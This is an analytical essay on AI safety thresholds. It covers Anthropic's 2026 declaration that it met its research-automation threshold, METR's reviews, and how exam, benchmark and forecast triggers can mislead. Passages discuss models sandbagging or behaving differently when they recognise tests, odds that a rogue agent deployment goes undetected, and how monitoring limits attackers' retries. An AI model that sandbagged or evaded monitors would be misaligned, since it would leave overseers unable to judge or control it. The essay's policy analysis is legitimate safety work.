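In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version of the same document was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

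In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the threshold, which is meant to give early warning.

At the start of November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 6 November, Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment and had not seen the removed evidence, wrote that Anthropic appeared to have crossed it already. Four days later, Anthropic amended its filing to say it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that it based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

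The day before, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had written that it did not think this model met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". As Zinner points out, both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. Under the policy, a doubling that Anthropic expects counts as well as one it observes. Observation alone could not have settled whether a doubling had occurred, because the estimate was 1.9 and its confidence interval extended well to either side of two.

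After the declaration, Anthropic's policy calls for delaying development in only two situations, and both depend on other companies. If Anthropic had clear evidence that no competitor would soon have such a model, it would delay as needed until it could make a strong argument that it had contained the risk of catastrophe. If it had strong evidence that all competitors with such models could make that argument, it would delay until its own safeguards were as good as theirs. Otherwise, Anthropic decides whether to pause.

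If Anthropic concludes that a model has crossed the threshold, covers it in a risk report, and removes important information from the public version, at least one independent reviewer must see the report with almost nothing removed and publish an opinion on it. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold, so this requirement did not apply to it.

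## What the gap means for setting safety thresholds

In November 2026 Anthropic declared that it had met its threshold for AI research. The same month, Epoch AI reported that no leading model had met its standard for staff work. Epoch's result does not show that safety thresholds can wait, nor do the exam results show that models crossed them years ago.

### What an exam result can justify

A rule that required new safeguards whenever a model passed a professional exam would cover almost every model, including small ones that a hospital could run on its own computers. Relaxing a safeguard because a model passed would be riskier. If a regulator let a chatbot advise patients without a doctor's supervision because it had passed the licensing exam, those patients might do no better than people with a search engine, judging by the Oxford experiment.

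Exams are cheap, and a developer can run one long before it could organise a trial with people. A model may well be able to recall the facts before it can apply them. These are good reasons to run further tests when a model passes.

A model's failure on an exam can help rule out a danger if the dangerous task requires the knowledge the exam tests. A narrow fail rules out very little, because better prompts can turn it into a pass, as they did for ChatGPT in accounting. But a model that falls 40 points short despite good prompts and tools probably lacks the knowledge.

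### Why low scores can mislead

Weak elicitation makes models look safer than they are. A tester may have two weeks, while someone who wants to misuse the model may have a year and a better scaffold than any available during the test. METR (2026) had access to Claude Mythos 5.1 for ten business days before its release and ran a few tests of its own, but it relied mainly on background knowledge and information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a member of staff. That was a sensible way to use ten days, but relying on the company's information makes it hard for an outsider to find an ability the company has missed.

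A model may also recognise that it is being tested. It may then behave better than it would at work if the test checks whether it behaves as its developer intended, or perform worse if the test measures ability. Researchers call deliberate underperformance sandbagging. Claude Fable 5.2 may have scored lower in the vending machine test because suspicion made it cautious, without intending to hide an ability.

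METR (2026) saw a risk that the model's awareness of being tested had weakened the results in Anthropic's report on possible sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) acknowledges that the company may underestimate both its models' hidden abilities and how often they recognise tests.

Developers can reduce both problems by using the best available scaffold, allowing many attempts and briefly training the model on similar tasks. If the model's score jumps after training on a few examples, it probably had most of the ability already. Developers can also compare test results with records of ordinary work, where the model has fewer signs that it is being tested.

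### When one success is enough

Claude Fable 5 succeeded on about 16% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. Few employers would rely on a worker with that record, but someone who can retry and recognise a success needs only one. If each try succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* tries is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

With a 16% chance of success per try, at least one of ten tries would succeed 83% of the time. Fable 5 had a budget of up to $150 per project, so ten tries would cost at most $1,500.

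But tries at the same task are seldom independent. On most tasks near its time horizon, GPT-5 either succeeded every time or failed every time. Suppose a model always succeeds on 10% of projects, succeeds half the time on another 12%, and never succeeds on the remaining 78%. Its average success rate is still 16%, but after ten tries at each project it would have completed only about 22% of them.

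This is less reassuring if the attacker does not care which target he hits. A model might always be able to break into 16% of company networks and never into the others. Ten attempts on one network would then be no better than one, but one attempt on each of ten randomly chosen networks would have the full 83% chance of getting into at least one. The retry calculation therefore fits a criminal looking for any poorly defended company better than a spy who needs the files of one particular laboratory.

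The attacker also has to be able to tell whether an attempt worked and to try again if it failed. An intruder knows at once whether a password worked, but someone following a model's instructions for growing a virus might need weeks of laboratory work to find out, and each attempt uses up materials and may attract attention. Monitoring can limit repeated attempts even when the attack takes place entirely on a computer. If the developer detects half of all failed attempts and permanently shuts the attacker out on the first detection, the chance of success within ten independent tries falls from 83% to 28%. It would fall less for an attacker who can open new accounts.

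### Harms that need sustained reliability

Other harms require an AI system to keep succeeding for a long time. One is a rogue deployment, in which agents run without their developer's knowledge or permission. If an agent has a 95% chance of going undetected each day, it has a 21% chance of lasting 30 days and about a 1% chance of lasting 90. Retrying helps less because the first discovery alerts the developer.

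METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed this danger with the participation of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to *AI Safety Assessment* (2026), a summary of the report, agents at the time could plausibly have started a minimal rogue deployment but could not have made it highly robust. Agents' failures at sustained work are relevant evidence because keeping a rogue deployment going also requires sustained work.

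Such evidence becomes outdated as models improve, and Anthropic's safety currently depends largely on it. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) examined the company's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July. The reviewers' best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models' abilities were limited rather than because of safeguards or alignment training.

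Jurkovic and colleagues called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they based it solely on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

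If a model is safe mainly because of what it cannot do, its developer has to make the safety case again for each stronger model, which is getting harder. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. The model sometimes misread subtle instructions and, in an open-ended research task, chose poor measures of success. METR concluded that the model was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but said that a more confident answer would require more time, tests and information.

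### How much time the gap buys

If AI does worse at real work than on benchmarks, a benchmark result may give people time to prepare before AI can do equally long tasks at work. Suppose benchmark horizons are *G* times as long as real-work horizons, and real-work horizons double every *D* months. They will then reach today's benchmark level in

*D* × log₂ *G* months

A 30-fold gap amounts to about 4.9 doublings. If both kinds of horizon double every 3.6 months, real work lags benchmarks by about 18 months. The lag changes a great deal with other plausible assumptions:

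| Gap today | Doubling every 3.6 months | Every 5 months | Every 7 months | Every 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 4 months | 5 months | 7 months | 18 months |
| 7-fold | 10 months | 14 months | 20 months | 51 months |
| 30-fold | 18 months | 25 months | 34 months | 88 months |

Each of these assumptions has some basis. The 50% horizon calculated from OpenAI's internal records doubled about every five months between March and October 2026, while the 80% horizon grew at a pace closer to one doubling every 18 months. METR originally estimated a doubling time of seven months for its benchmark tasks. If OpenAI's time estimates describe people who already know the code, the difference at OpenAI would shrink to roughly the smaller gaps. The lag could therefore be anything from four months to more than seven years.

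The gap also widens if real-work horizons grow more slowly than benchmark horizons. If real-work horizons double every 5 months and benchmark horizons every 3.6 months, a 30-fold gap would grow to about 110-fold in the 25 months that real-work horizons take to reach today's benchmark level. The lag would shrink if AI sped up AI research, or if developers found better ways to train models on work that a computer cannot score.

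A more basic problem with relying on this delay is that it may be shorter for dangerous tasks. The 30-fold figure comes from research work, much of it messy, and a dangerous task may be tidier. An agent trying to break into a computer can test each idea and see whether it worked, much as it can in a benchmark, so the delay for cyberattacks might be close to zero even if it is long for jobs that depend on judgment. AI research contains both kinds of work, because a computer can check whether a training script runs faster but cannot easily check whether an experiment was worth running. Assuming the same delay for every threshold would therefore overestimate it for some dangers and underestimate it for others.

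### Whether to act before an ability appears

A threshold that takes effect too early also does harm. Arvind Narayanan, a computer science professor at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor have made the best-known case against restricting AI in anticipation of catastrophe. Their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, argues that organisations don't give a system consequential decisions until it has worked reliably in less critical settings. Firms also have to build products and change how they work. *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, by Cotra and Narayanan, discusses something else that could slow progress. An agent that books travel may need to fail in the real world before it can learn from its mistakes, and customers may not want it to make those mistakes on their trips.

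Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether the email will be used for marketing or fraud. They therefore want the main defences against deliberate misuse to be outside the model, such as in email filters, web browsers and the checks that suppliers make before selling biological materials.

*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a 2026 essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes the drawbacks of restricting models themselves. Restrictions burden companies and ordinary users, most of whom intend no harm, and can deprive defenders of useful tools. For example, programs that find software flaws on a scale no person could match have been freely available for years and became important for defence. Restrictions on AI are also hard to maintain, because AI has no physical bottleneck comparable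 to enriched uranium for nuclear weapons, and models that anyone can download are only months behind the best.

If restrictions gain only a few months, Kapoor and Narayanan would rather governments focus on resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. They propose helping schools, hospitals and power grids find their own weaknesses, rewarding people who report software flaws, and screening orders for synthetic biological material. These measures help whether or not an attacker uses AI. The researchers concede that the US government has been slow to adopt them.

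Slow diffusion offers the least protection against some of the dangers that thresholds cover. As Kapoor and Narayanan themselves point out, an attacker does not have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. Nor does an AI developer, which can use a new model in its own research before any customer sees it and has staff who are willing to try it. The journalist Derek Thompson, whose essay they were answering (Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*), accepts that AI has been slow to affect jobs. By their account, he still supports extraordinary government action, because dangerous abilities can emerge that even the developers did not foresee.

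The time needed to build safeguards is another reason to act early. If a developer needs *L* months to prepare and horizons double every *D* months, horizons grow by a factor of 2^(*L*/*D*) during that time. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, they grow about threefold in six months and tenfold in a year. A developer that needs a year to prepare for agents capable of a dangerous 40-hour task should therefore start when agents can do similar tasks of about four hours, because waiting until it observes the dangerous ability would make its safeguards a year late.

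Extra time also helps developers find faults in their safeguards. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the report, notes that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers. The discovery led the company to revise its assessment of chemical and biological risk.

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk because further research might show that the true risk is zero. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032. Further measurements settled the question. But the astronomers had seven years, so they could wait for better evidence with little risk. People who want early thresholds doubt there will be as much time with AI.

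The two sides agree more on mild measures than on severe ones. Kapoor and Narayanan consider voluntary testing before a model's release a relatively modest intervention that could, if done well, give defenders time to prepare. They are much more worried about licences for AI companies and limits on openly available models. Better security, detailed logs and outside review have comparatively small downsides if an alarm proves false, so weak evidence can justify them. Blocking a release deprives many people of a useful tool and should require much stronger evidence.

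### Choosing a trigger

A safety policy could respond to any of four kinds of evidence besides exams. A safety margin here means acting when a model reaches a set fraction of the dangerous level, such as the four-hour tasks in the example above.

| Trigger | Speed | Cost | Ease of gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift trial | Slow, often months | High | Moderate, because the developer may choose the participants, task and pass mark |
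| Work records | Fast once logging is in place | Low to moderate | High without outside access |
| Safety margin on a test | Fast if a suitable test exists | Low, apart from making new tests | Moderate, because weak elicitation keeps scores down |
| Expected ability | Earliest | Low | High, because the developer can choose its forecast |

Uplift trials come closest to measuring misuse, and they have influenced safeguards. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a statement in which Dario Amodei attributes Anthropic's strong biological safeguards to "concerning results in bio uplift trials" and to possible misuse attempts that the company blocked. But if a trial takes four months and horizons double every 3.6 months, by the end of the trial the newest models will have more than twice the horizon of the model tested.

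Work records are faster, but small counting choices can change what they appear to show. In Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, a summary of a staff survey counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR says it would probably have disagreed with the report's conclusion based on the report's evidence alone. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model. It recommended a larger survey with more detailed answer options, and other evidence that would give earlier warning.

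Outside access makes such records harder to manipulate. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's. Anthropic could have vetoed the October review but cannot veto this team's reports, though it can require narrow redactions. The public still has to trust the evaluators when, as in November, the company removes much of their evidence.

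A safety margin is easy to apply as long as models still fail the test. Models no longer fail Anthropic's best task-based tests of AI research, so developers would have to keep making harder ones. Someone outside the company should also check that staff seriously tried to get high scores from the model.

Only a forecast can trigger safeguards before any model shows the warning signs, and Anthropic's November declaration rested partly on one. But forecasts can be wrong in either direction. Cotra's January forecast of METR's time horizons for the end of 2026 was too low, so a policy based on it would have triggered safeguards too late. Her March forecast was well above the November figure and would have triggered them too early.

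A company that wants to delay action could pick the forecast that suits it, or rewrite the rule. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critique of Anthropic's policy, objects that the policy relies on flexibility and a "strong argument", and that the company can change it at any time. One remedy would be to use the triggers in sequence. A forecast or a safety margin would start the inexpensive precautions, and outsiders with access to work records or trial results would advise on the expensive ones. To limit gaming, the developer would publish the forecasting method, the test and the size of the margin before training the model.
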